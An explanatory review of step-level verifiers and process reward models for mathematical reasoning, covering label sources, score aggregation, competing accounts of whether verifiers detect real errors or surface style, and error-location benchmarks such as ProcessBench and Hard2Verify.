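# Do step-level verifiers find the real error or respond to surface style?

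## What step-level verifiers are and how they are trained

A step-level verifier is a model that reads a written solution and judges its individual steps. Researchers build these verifiers because large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, tackle hard problems by writing out their reasoning step by step, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. Most of the work so far deals with mathematics, where experts can usually settle whether a step is right. A verifier that reliably found mistakes would help developers pick good solutions and train better models, and it might help people supervise work they can't check unaided. It is unclear whether existing verifiers find mistakes reliably. A verifier might give a step a low score because the step contains a mistake, or because of its length, tone or layout, or because the final answer looks wrong.

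Here is a word problem for children. A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens. The staff throw out 8 broken pens and pack the rest in bags of 4. How many bags do they fill?

| Step | Correct solution | Faulty solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 pens | 3 × 12 = 36 pens |
| 2 | 36 − 8 = 28 unbroken pens | 36 − 8 = 24 unbroken pens |
| 3 | 28 ÷ 4 = 7 bags | 24 ÷ 4 = 6 bags |

The error is in step 2. The division in step 3 is done correctly, but it uses a wrong number, so its answer is wrong. A verifier that finds the real error should mark down step 2, whether the solution is curt or chatty.

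### Scores, critiques and final answers

A process reward model, or PRM, outputs a number for each step. To score step 2 it reads the problem and steps 1 and 2 (the "prefix") and nothing later. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, write down a common recipe. The developer picks one token to stand for "correct" and another for "incorrect", say a plus and a minus sign, and reads off the model's logits for them, the raw scores behind a language model's choice of next token. A softmax then turns the two logits into a number between 0 and 1:

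$$r_j = \frac{e^{l_+}}{e^{l_+} + e^{l_-}}$$

Here $r_j$ is the score after step $j$, and $l_+$ and $l_-$ are the logits of the plus and the minus. If the logits after the false subtraction in step 2 are 1 for the plus and 3 for the minus, the score is about 0.12. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, and equal logits give 0.5. Other PRMs pass a single output through a sigmoid function, the form that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) gives. The calculation is the same, with the single output in place of the difference.

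Locating an error from step scores requires a cutoff. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5. The first step that scores below 0.5 is the predicted error, and if no step does, the solution counts as correct.

A critique model writes out its check in words before giving a verdict. For the faulty solution, it might write that step 1 holds, that 36 − 8 is 28 rather than 24, and that step 2 is therefore the first error. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) argues that the written check can catch subtle mistakes that a direct score misses. This approach can also require fewer labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and Logeswaran (2025) trained a verifier to write a check of every step, using 1% of the step labels in PRM800K, the standard human-labelled dataset, and it beat PRMs that only give scores. Written checks take more computing time,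 since the verifier has to generate the text for each solution.

A written critique can also help the model that wrote the solution correct it. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from AIME, an American competition exam. A small GPT model had the right strategy but counted one boundary case twice in step 5. When the feedback was only that the answer was wrong, with a suggestion to try a different approach, the model dropped its strategy and made a new mistake. When the critique pointed out the double count in step 5, the model fixed that step and got the right answer. This is one selected example, and the critique in it happened to be right.

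An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one for comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI paper that set off much of the interest in PRMs. Their training labels came mostly from automatic checks of final answers. Such a model should score the six-bag solution low, but it can't show that the error is in step 2. Automatic answer checks also label a solution correct when it has a right answer but wrong reasoning.

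Sometimes a step-level verifier and a verifier of final answers differ only in the question the model is given. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the same judge model gets two multiple-choice questions about a solution. The first is whether the final answer is correct, and the second is which step is the earliest to contain an error, with "no step" among the options.

### Where the labels come from

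A PRM's score looks like a probability, but the event it refers to depends on the labels in the PRM's training data. Developers get these labels in quite different ways.

The oldest source of step labels is human annotators. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. They collected labels for 1,560 solutions. Six months later, Lightman and colleagues used a similar approach on a far larger scale and with harder problems. Their labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution. They mostly labelled solutions that the team's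 current PRM had rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since these were the most likely to improve it. A negative label covered unreasonable steps as well as false ones. A human label therefore records whether a person who knows the answer found the step acceptable, and is somewhat noisy.

Hand labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. They cut a solution off after a given step, let a language model (the "completer") finish it several times, and counted how many of the $N$ continuations reached the known answer. The count yields either of two labels:

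$$\text{soft label} = \frac{\text{continuations with the right answer}}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if at least one is right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the completer starts from the false step "36 − 8 = 24" and runs eight times. Six runs use the 24 and end at six bags. Two runs correct the error and end at seven, the right answer. The soft label is 0.25, but the hard label is 1, so the false step goes into the training data as a good one. A correct step can also be labeled as bad if a weak completer makes mistakes in every run that follows it.

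Wang and colleagues compared their continuation labels with 160 hand-labelled steps from grade-school problems and found 86% accuracy with four continuations. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives. On the harder problems of PRM800K, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that hard labels from seven different sampling models were right only 61% to 67% of the time. In *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), two completers labelled the same 1,000 solutions and agreed on 79% of the steps, with less agreement in the longer solutions. This disagreement is the most telling result, because whether 36 − 8 equals 24 doesn't depend on which model completes the solution. A continuation label measures the chance that one particular model succeeds from a given step, so a PRM trained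 on such labels may learn not to penalize bad reasoning that tends to lead to the right answer.

Developers can also ask another language model to judge each step. The labels are then that model's opinions, and they miss the errors it misses. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared all three sources of labels by training a PRM on each. They tested the PRMs on *ProcessBench*, for which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the earliest error in model-written solutions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5, the one trained on a judge's labels 46.5 and the one trained on continuation labels 40.1. The PRM with human labels scored highest despite having less than a third as much data. But its training data also contained different solutions, so the comparison between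 the other two, which used the same 860,000 samples, is cleaner.

Judge labels seem more reliable for some kinds of step than for others. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for documents and reason over them, reports a hand check of 50 labelled solutions that agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. In a second audit, by a stronger model, agreement was high on answer steps but barely above chance on intermediate reasoning steps (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On those intermediate steps, the judge had to decide whether a step added new, useful information, which is a vaguer question than whether a subtraction is right.

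Labels from a formal proof checker can also be wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels each step by translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In one of its examples, a mathematically sound step is labeled "incorrect" because the translation names a library theorem in a form that Lean rejects.

### From step scores to a score for the solution

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number, using a rule called the aggregation. Suppose a PRM gives the steps of the faulty pen solution 0.95, 0.20 and 0.80, and gives the correct solution middling scores. The third row adds two true but pointless opening steps to the faulty solution. All the scores are invented.

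| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.95, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Correct | 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Faulty, padded | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Taking the minimum step score selects the correct solution every time. Taking the mean selects it until there is enough padding to raise the faulty solution's average above the correct one's. Using only the last step's score selects the faulty solution from the start, even though the PRM gave the bad subtraction a low score. A selection system can therefore choose a padded, faulty solution even when its PRM has located the error.

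Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which has the opposite bias. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, so longer solutions tend to score lower. This made little difference in their tests, where 78.2% of problems were solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. The bias can matter when a solution is missing a step. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) deletes a logically necessary step from a solution and measures how the ranking changes. Deleting a step removes a factor below one, so the product can rise even though the argument is worse. In all 14 combinations of PRM and benchmark, the selected solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which corrects for length.

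No rule for combining step scores is best in every case, in good part because PRMs are trained on different kinds of labels. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on continuation labels, while the minimum or product worked better for those trained on human or judge labels. When a score estimates the chance of eventual success, the last score already covers the whole solution. If three steps each score 0.9, the estimated chance of success is 90% after each one, so multiplying the scores to get 0.73 makes no sense. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) also got its best results from the last step's score, using soft continuation labels, and notes that this amounts to using the PRM as an outcome model.

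A PRM that looks for the first wrong step needs different arithmetic. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to output $h(t)$, the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step $t$ given that it was still on track before. The probability of getting through all $T$ steps is then

$$S(T) = (1-h(1))(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(T)).$$

With values of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.10 for the pen solution, that comes to 0.17. Multiplying is correct here because each factor assumes that the earlier steps were correct. A score of 0.2 from this model measures something different from a 0.2 from a model that predicts eventual success, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell which kind of model produced it.

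### What counts as the first error

The first error is the earliest step that makes a false claim or does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. In the faulty solution, that is step 2 however one interprets this definition, but the first error is less clear in real solutions.

The first false step may not be the one that ruins the answer. Suppose the solution had opened with "3 × 12 = 38, no, 36" and then made the same bad subtraction. The first false claim would be in step 1, but it would do no harm, and the wrong answer would still come from step 2. *InT* (2026) targets the harmful step because its purpose is to rewrite solutions so that a model avoids the mistake. Its instructions are to find the first "critical" error, one that derails the reasoning and that no later step repairs. Uesato and colleagues combined both ideas in the label "major mistake", which covered a step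 that is incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution, so a true step that led to a dead end also counted.

"Does not follow" can also be interpreted in different ways. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. In some solutions, a verifier that applies the stricter standard will flag an earlier step than the experts did, and the benchmark will mark its answer wrong.

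Step 3, "24 ÷ 4 = 6", is harder to label because it is correct arithmetic on a wrong value. Zheng and colleagues use much the same example to explain why their benchmark requires finding only the earliest error: the algebra after a wrong value can be valid without helping to solve the problem. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first mistake incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues mostly stopped labelling at that mistake. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, does not automatically treat unchanged steps after an error as wrong.

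Current models make this harder because they often correct their own errors partway through a solution. Yang and colleagues therefore count a later step as wrong if it builds on the error, and as correct if it repairs the error or starts afresh. They also ran older PRMs on solutions with correct final answers. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* accepted 79% of the solutions without any error, but only 27% of those that contained an error and recovered from it. A Qwen model accepted 98% and 88%, respectively. Rejecting a recovered solution is too harsh if the verifier is judging the finished argument, but a verifier that has to find the first false step should flag the error.

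### What people use them for

Verifiers are most commonly used for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many solutions and the verifier picks one. Lightman and colleagues chose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. A verifier can also guide a search while the model is still writing a solution. Yang and colleagues sampled eight candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there.

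In training, the scores serve as rewards. Wang and colleagues rewarded a small model, Mistral-7B, after each step, and its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. Errors in the verifier do more harm in training, because the model learns to produce whatever earns a high score.

A verifier can also alert a human reviewer to a suspicious step. This use is the closest to scalable oversight, which means trying to supervise AI work that people cannot reliably check on their own. It is also the most demanding use, because the verifier has to flag the right step. Best-of-N works as long as the verifier ranks good solutions above bad ones, for whatever reason, but a reviewer sent to step 3 of the pen problem will find a correct division there.

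## Three accounts of what a verifier responds to

A verifier will direct that reviewer to the right step only if its scores respond to the false subtraction itself, and researchers disagree about how much they do. Many people who build verifiers think verifiers have learned to recognize errors, though imperfectly (the error account). Some critics think verifiers mainly recognize the look of good reasoning (the style account). Others think verifiers check whether the parts of a solution agree with each other and with the expected answer (the agreement account).

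### The error account

According to the error account, a verifier misses errors because its training labels were poor or the model is too weak, and developers can fix both. Zhang and colleagues, whose PRMs several later teams have tested, argue for this view. To get cleaner labels than continuations alone provide, they kept a solution for training only if the continuation labels and a judge model placed the error at the same step. The two methods go wrong for different reasons, so a step they agree on is more likely to be the real error. They conclude that their approach "genuinely teaches PRMs to assess the correctness of intermediate reasoning steps".

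They infer this from *ProcessBench*, where the verifier has to identify the first error. The inference has some force, because a vague sense that the six-bag solution is bad would be enough to reject it but not to choose between step 2 and step 3.

*LeanPRM* applies the same idea using labels from a proof checker. A strong model writes each proof in ordinary mathematical prose, with a formal version alongside, and never sees the checker's output, so the errors are ones it made while trying to prove the theorem. The training reward multiplies the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts by the share of incorrect steps that it flags, so approving every step of a faulty proof earns no credit for the steps. A verifier can get partial credit without flagging the first error, because *LeanPRM* labels every later step incorrect too. One that flagged only step 3 of the pen solution would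 still get half the credit. The hope is that the same procedure will yield better verifiers as models write longer and harder proofs.

Some benchmark builders share this outlook but want harder tests. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify* from recent competition problems, most of them open-ended, and solutions by leading models. A verifier that has memorized the right answer to the pen problem can reject a six-bag solution without checking its steps. They argue that a verifier can't do this with a proof and has to assess its steps.

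### The style account

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, call current PRMs "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". This phrase overstates their view, which is that PRMs detect local features of a solution, including the correctness of individual steps, but miss global ones, such as whether the solution is making progress. For example, a solution that restated the pen problem three times would make no progress, even though it contained no false step. Their evidence comes largely from an experiment in which they trained models against PRMs.

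The best argument for the style account comes from the training data. Zheng and colleagues, in *CoLD*, point out that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. Length and correctness then go together in the data, and a PRM can lower its training error by using length as a cue. They draw this as a causal graph with two paths from a step to its score:

$$\text{step} \to \text{correctness} \to \text{score} \qquad\qquad \text{step} \to \text{length} \to \text{score}$$

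A step should affect its score only through its correctness. They define length bias as the change in score when a step's length varies while its meaning and correctness stay fixed. Their graph also includes fluency, but they consider its effect minor, so they disagree with Tiwari and colleagues about which surface feature matters.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, blame imbalanced labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, because a failed solution usually contains several good steps before its first error. A PRM could match almost three quarters of the step labels by approving every step. The usual training objective also treats each step separately, without comparing right steps with wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues argue that PRMs trained this way learn to reward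 fluency and local plausibility more than correctness. But the imbalance alone would only make a PRM lenient. For a PRM to prefer polished steps, polish must also correlate with correctness in the data. Zheng and colleagues try to explain this kind of correlation for length.

"Style" covers several things, and a PRM might respond to one and ignore another. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) treats three as separate hypotheses. A PRM might give higher scores to solutions with redundant steps, score a step partly by its position in the solution, or reward assured phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

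### The agreement account

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, argue that reward models put "structural consistency over causal correctness". They base their argument on comparisons like the following. Suppose a verifier sees the correct solution to the pen problem without the problem itself, so that the steps still fit together. Then suppose it sees the problem with the number of broken pens changed to 20, while the solution still subtracts 8. A verifier that works from the problem should do badly in both cases, whereas one that only checks for agreement should be affected by the changed number but hardly by the missing problem. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an error such as 36 − 8 = 24 is visible without the problem. A verifier that recognized errors could therefore often find them without the problem too.

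The other half of the account concerns the final answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) study language models that read another model's reasoning and flag errors. A verifier with a trusted reference answer of 7 can tell that the six-bag solution contains an error without reading the steps. If the solution ends at seven bags, matching the answers doesn't show whether the steps are correct. Yeadon and colleagues therefore treat solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning as the most important cases. They grant that relying on a trustworthy answer isn't irrational, but a test that supplies the answer measures both the ability to check an argument and the ability to compare conclusions.

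Withholding the reference answer may not be enough, because a capable model can work out the answer itself. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, call this fault "answer confirmation bias". A model with this bias solves the problem, finds that the solution it is checking ends in the same answer, and then overlooks a bad step or invents a justification for it. They suspect the cause is training that rewards models for correct answers and gives them little reason to examine other people's arguments.

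PRMs don't write their own solution, but Sun and colleagues suggest that they may inherit the bias through continuation labels. If a solution skips a necessary step, a strong completer can fill the gap and still reach the right answer, so the gap gets a good label. They also conjecture that PRMs give too little weight to earlier steps, and so accept a step that is fine by itself but unsupported by what precedes it. This second conjecture is hard to reconcile with the view of Xu and colleagues, because a PRM that neglects earlier steps is unlikely to be checking whether the steps agree.

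### What each account predicts

The table applies each account, in its pure form, to four versions of the pen solution.

| Version of the solution | Error account | Style account | Agreement account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A padded but correct step 2: "Now we carefully take the 8 broken pens away from our 36 pens, and 36 − 8 = 28" | Score of step 2 stays the same | Score of step 2 rises | Score of step 2 stays the same |
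| A confident false step 2: "Clearly, 36 − 8 = 24" | Score of step 2 stays low | Score of step 2 rises | "Clearly" makes no difference |
| An error carried through: "36 − 8 = 24", then "24 ÷ 4 = 6" | Step 2 scores low; step 3 depends on how the training labels treat later steps | Both steps score well if they read well | Step 3 scores well unless 6 clashes with the expected answer |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning: steps 1 and 2 are correct, then "3 boxes + 4 pens per bag = 7 bags" | Step 3 scores low | Step 3 scores well if it reads well | Step 3 scores well because 7 is the expected answer |

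A PRM scores step 2 before seeing step 3, so its score for step 2 can't depend on whether step 3 carries the error forward. A critique model usually reads the whole solution, and might detect the false 24 more easily if step 3 went back to using 28. Pandit and colleagues count any step that rests on a mistake as wrong, which would include step 3. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes instead of single steps, on the grounds that the correctness of a step is ill-defined after an error. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too.

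The two parts of the agreement account can also conflict. If a solution contains "36 − 8 = 24" followed by "28 ÷ 4 = 7", its steps disagree with each other but its answer is right. A verifier that compares steps should flag this solution, while one that compares answers should accept it.

A verifier can fit more than one account. The causal graph in *CoLD* has a path through correctness and another through length, and both can be active in the same PRM. A PRM might catch most false sums, score long steps slightly higher, and rely on the answer when a step is missing. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much each factor contributes. The mix probably changes with the difficulty of the problem, since a verifier that can't follow the mathematics can use only the style and the answer. Some errors can't be used to tell the accounts apart. For example, "36 − 8 = 24" is both a false step and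 an inconsistency among three numbers on the same line.

### Where the accounts divide

Supporters of the error account put the most weight on benchmark scores. Shihab and colleagues object that these scores measure agreement with labels on solutions as models naturally write them. If longer steps tend to be correct in those solutions, a verifier can do well partly by favouring length. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) worry instead that a verifier can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Their benchmark of university-level proofs therefore grades where the verifier locates the error and how it explains it, as well as its verdict. It also separates fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix.

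Style edits seem to be the most direct test of the style account. Tiwari and colleagues require a PRM's score to stay about the same after an edit that preserves meaning. A large change would count against the error account, but a stable score would be weaker evidence for it than it seems, because a pure fluency detector would also pass when one fluent sentence is reworded as another.

A change in the score of a whole solution can mislead in the other direction. Padding can raise the mean of the step scores, as it did for the faulty pen solution, and Shihab and colleagues work out by how much. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar{r}$, and someone inserts $m$ redundant steps with an average score of $\bar{r}_{\text{ins}}$, the mean changes by

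$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar{r}_{\text{ins}} - \bar{r}\right).$$

If a correct three-step solution has a mean score of 0.72, inserting two true but pointless steps that score 0.95 each raises the mean by about 0.09, even if the PRM scores the original steps the same as before. This increase does not show that the PRM favors padding, because the inserted steps are true and it scored them as true.

Planted errors test the opposite requirement, that scores should fall sharply when the reasoning breaks. Pandit and colleagues doubt that errors inserted by a language model resemble those models make on their own. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted error may also leave traces in the wording, and a verifier could react to those. But natural errors come in whatever style the model used, so tests that use them can't separate style from correctness without some editing. The choice of error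 also matters. A false sum that clashes with the next line should lower the score under both the error account and the agreement account, but if the error is carried through every later step, a verifier that only compares steps has much less to detect.

A verifier's overall score doesn't measure how much its verdicts depend on the final answer. Yeadon and colleagues recommend an answer-blind test, which withholds the reference answer, and reporting results separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. They also propose keeping the reasoning fixed and changing only the answer that the verifier treats as correct. A verifier that judged only the reasoning would give the same verdict each time. An answer-blind test alone can't rule out the bias that Sun and colleagues describe, because the verifier may have worked out the answer itself.

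The accounts also suggest different fixes. If verifiers lack good labels, the approach of *LeanPRM* should keep helping as the models that write the proofs improve. Zheng and colleagues accept that PRMs have a length bias but think developers can estimate it and subtract it from the score. Agrawal and colleagues would change the training objective so that a PRM learns from pairs in which a right and a wrong step follow the same beginning. None of these fixes is certain to help a verifier that relies on the final answer. If its training data contain few solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning, checking the answer will agree with the labels nearly every time, so training does little to teach it anything else.

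## What benchmarks of error location measure

The evidence for the error account comes largely from benchmarks in which a verifier has to find where a solution goes wrong. The same score can mean quite different things on different benchmarks, because they contain different kinds of mistakes and give credit for different things.

### Where the errors and labels come from

*ProcessBench*, by Zheng and colleagues, contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, so the errors are the models' own. For each solution, a verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that every step is correct. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Disagreement was common, even though the annotators had a reference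 solution. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never got three matching labels. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but the benchmark probably leans towards errors whose location is easy to agree on.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses planted errors instead. GPT-4o rewrote solutions from PRM800K that human labellers had found correct throughout, introducing a particular kind of flaw into each. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of those edits correct and reasonable.

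Planting errors lets a researcher choose their type, and *PRMBench* has nine categories. Two cover redundant steps and circular reasoning. Four cover false claims, contradictions between steps, theorems used where they don't apply, and false claims stated very confidently. Three cover missing conditions, subtly altered statements, and different correct solutions to the same problem, which the verifier should accept. A redundant step isn't an error under the definition of "first error" used so far, so part of a verifier's *PRMBench* score reflects whether it penalizes redundancy.

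The confidence category can't settle much about whether verifiers respond to style. Showing that a confident tone sways a verifier would require the same false claim in a neutral tone, and Song and colleagues didn't pair their cases that way. Their results give little sign that a confident tone makes errors harder to detect. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest PRM they tested, scored 78.6 on confident errors and 73.7 on ordinary false claims. Even this comparison is weak, because the confident errors come later in the solutions (the first is at step 11.4 on average, against step 8.0), and the PRMs generally did better on later errors.

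Pandit and colleagues returned to natural errors for *Hard2Verify*, but took them from much stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and reviewing the labels. They marked 42% of the steps wrong, partly because steps that rest on an earlier error or lack enough support also count as wrong. In one solution, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators caught this, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

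*AdvancedMathBench*, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026, has 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics. To select hard cases, they had one model check each proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. Experts then marked the first fatal error, meaning one that invalidates the proof, and any recoverable errors before it. One proof argues that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up a sign convention, which is easy to repair. Step 9 takes the only candidate for the minimum to be the minimum without showing that a minimum exists, which is fatal. The right answer on *ProcessBench* would probably be step 5, but *AdvancedMathBench* requires a verifier to find step 9, and also step 5 for full marks.

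The experts who labelled these proofs could also see model-written assessments, which they were told not to trust. Showing them these assessments is a sensible way to save time, but it may have biased the labels towards the kinds of error that models detect.

### What earns credit

The *ProcessBench* score, called F1, combines two accuracies. $A_{\text{faulty}}$ is the share of faulty solutions for which the verifier names the right step, and $A_{\text{sound}}$ is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. F1 is their harmonic mean:

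$$F_1 = \frac{2 \, A_{\text{faulty}} \, A_{\text{sound}}}{A_{\text{faulty}} + A_{\text{sound}}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a verifier that approves everything scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 50%. Pandit and colleagues call this score "balanced F1" to distinguish it from the F1 in most machine-learning papers, which combines precision and recall. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports precision and recall on *Hard2Verify* instead, and those figures can't be converted directly into balanced F1.

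Suppose a verifier reads 100 faulty and 100 sound solutions. It flags 80 of the faulty ones but names the right step in only 50 of those 80, and it accepts 90 of the sound ones. Its F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.90 / 1.40, or about 0.64. If the benchmark tested only detection, not localization, any flag on a faulty solution would count and the score would be 2 × 0.80 × 0.90 / 1.70, or about 0.85. GPT-5 had a similar gap on *Hard2Verify*, scoring 89.5 for judging whole solutions and 69.7 for naming the first error.

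Detecting a faulty solution can be much easier than it sounds, because a verifier that can solve the problem can flag a wrong final answer without checking the steps. Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for *ProcessBench*, and their counts imply that 1,700 of its 2,221 faulty solutions end in a wrong answer.

A verifier must name a step to earn credit on a faulty solution, but it can earn some of that credit by guessing. First errors in *ProcessBench* tend to come early, and on the two easier sets of problems a large share fall within the first four steps. If 30% of faulty solutions have their first error at step 2, a verifier that flags 80 of 100 faulty solutions and always names step 2 will be correct on about 24 of them. If it also accepts 90 of 100 sound solutions, its F1 is about 0.38, even though it does nothing to locate the errors.

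One can correct for this with the formula behind the kappa statistic:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{L - L_{\text{chance}}}{1 - L_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $L$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier correctly identifies the first error, and $L_{\text{chance}}$ is the share that guessing would get right. If the verifier finds the first error in 50% of faulty solutions and each solution has five steps, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and the corrected score is 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.375. If always guessing step 2 is right 30% of the time, the corrected score against that baseline is 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29. The second baseline is fairer for a trained verifier, which may have learned from its training data where errors usually fall.

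Misjudging the chance score can also make a verifier look worse than it is. The best PRM in *Hard2Verify* scored 37.3 at finding the first error, which is poor but well above chance. *Hard2Verify* reports that PRMs did worse than random guessing because it takes 50 as a random guesser's score. But its solutions have about nine steps each, so someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to flag a solution and then picked a step at random would score about 10.

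Benchmarks that score every step, such as *PRMBench* and the main task of *Hard2Verify*, give credit for near misses. If step 4 of a nine-step proof is wrong and every later step depends on it, a verifier that notices nothing until step 6 still labels seven of the nine steps correctly. This probably helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 on steps but only 52.5 on first errors. The prompt also mattered. When Pandit and colleagues read off the first error from the model's step-by-step verdicts instead of asking for it directly, Gemini's first-error score rose to 62.8 and GPT-5's rose from 69.7 to 75.7, perhaps because labelling each step forces a model to look at each one.

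*AdvancedMathBench* scores a verifier's reasons as well as its verdict, which requires a judge. Kong and colleagues use the open model gpt-oss-120b to compare the verifier's written assessment with the expert's notes. The model agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. A verifier gets full credit on a faulty proof if it finds every relevant error, for the right reason and without serious false alarms. It gets 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses smaller ones, and 0.5 if it rejects the proof but misses the fatal error. A verifier could therefore reject every faulty proof for the wrong reason and still get half the credit, so the benchmark's scores are a generous measure of localization, even though they are lower than scores for the verdict alone.

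### Specialized PRMs and general models

In the original *ProcessBench* tests of December 2024, general language models that wrote critiques did better than PRMs trained for the task. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o 61.9, against 56.5 for the best PRM. PRMs have since improved. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 78.3, and much smaller PRMs have come fairly close. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reported 69.5 for a 7-billion-parameter PRM that first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, then scores the step. Qwen's PRM of the same size scored 73.5. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported 65.8 for a 4-billion-parameter PRM that used only a fifth of PRM800K.

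Papers still compare new verifiers with old models. *GPRM* (2026), from November, lists GPT-4o's score of 61.9 among its baselines. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so beating its score is little evidence of how a new PRM compares with current models.

The table gives the strongest results from the benchmark papers and the later work on PRMs. The rows use different scoring rules, so results can only be compared within a row.

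| Task | Strongest PRM | Strongest general model |
|---|---|---|
| *ProcessBench*, first error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B: 78.3 | o1-mini: 87.9 (2024) |
| *PRMBench*, every step | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B: 68.2 | Gemini 2.0 Thinking: 68.8 (early 2025) |
| *Hard2Verify*, every step | UniversalPRM-7B: 60.3 | GPT-5: 85.8 (2025) |
| *Hard2Verify*, first error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B: 37.3 | GPT-5: 69.7 (2025) |
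| *AdvancedMathBench*, verdict and reasons | No PRM tested | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 65.1 (July 2026) |

On *PRMBench*, the two kinds of verifier score nearly the same, noticeably below the human score of 83.8. They differ more on harder mathematics. The same Qwen PRM scores 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, where the task is also to name the first error.

One likely reason is that a PRM usually has to score a step without writing out any reasoning. On *Hard2Verify*, letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer raised its step score from 61.5 to 74.6. Pandit and colleagues also tried a majority vote over many quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B, but this hardly helped. Critique models also have the advantage of reading the whole solution. *GPRM* shows its verifier the later steps too, but this means that a search has to complete each partial solution before the verifier can score its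 latest step.

Weaker verifiers mostly fail by approving too much. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench* but only 2.5 on the first-error task of *Hard2Verify*, where it hardly ever located an error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also notes that finding errors is generally harder than recognizing correct solutions. This is partly because a verifier only has to answer "all correct" for a sound solution, but must choose among several steps for a faulty one. However, the bias also appears when verifiers judge one step at a time. On *PRMBench*, the PRM ReasonEval-7B correctly judged 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the wrong ones.

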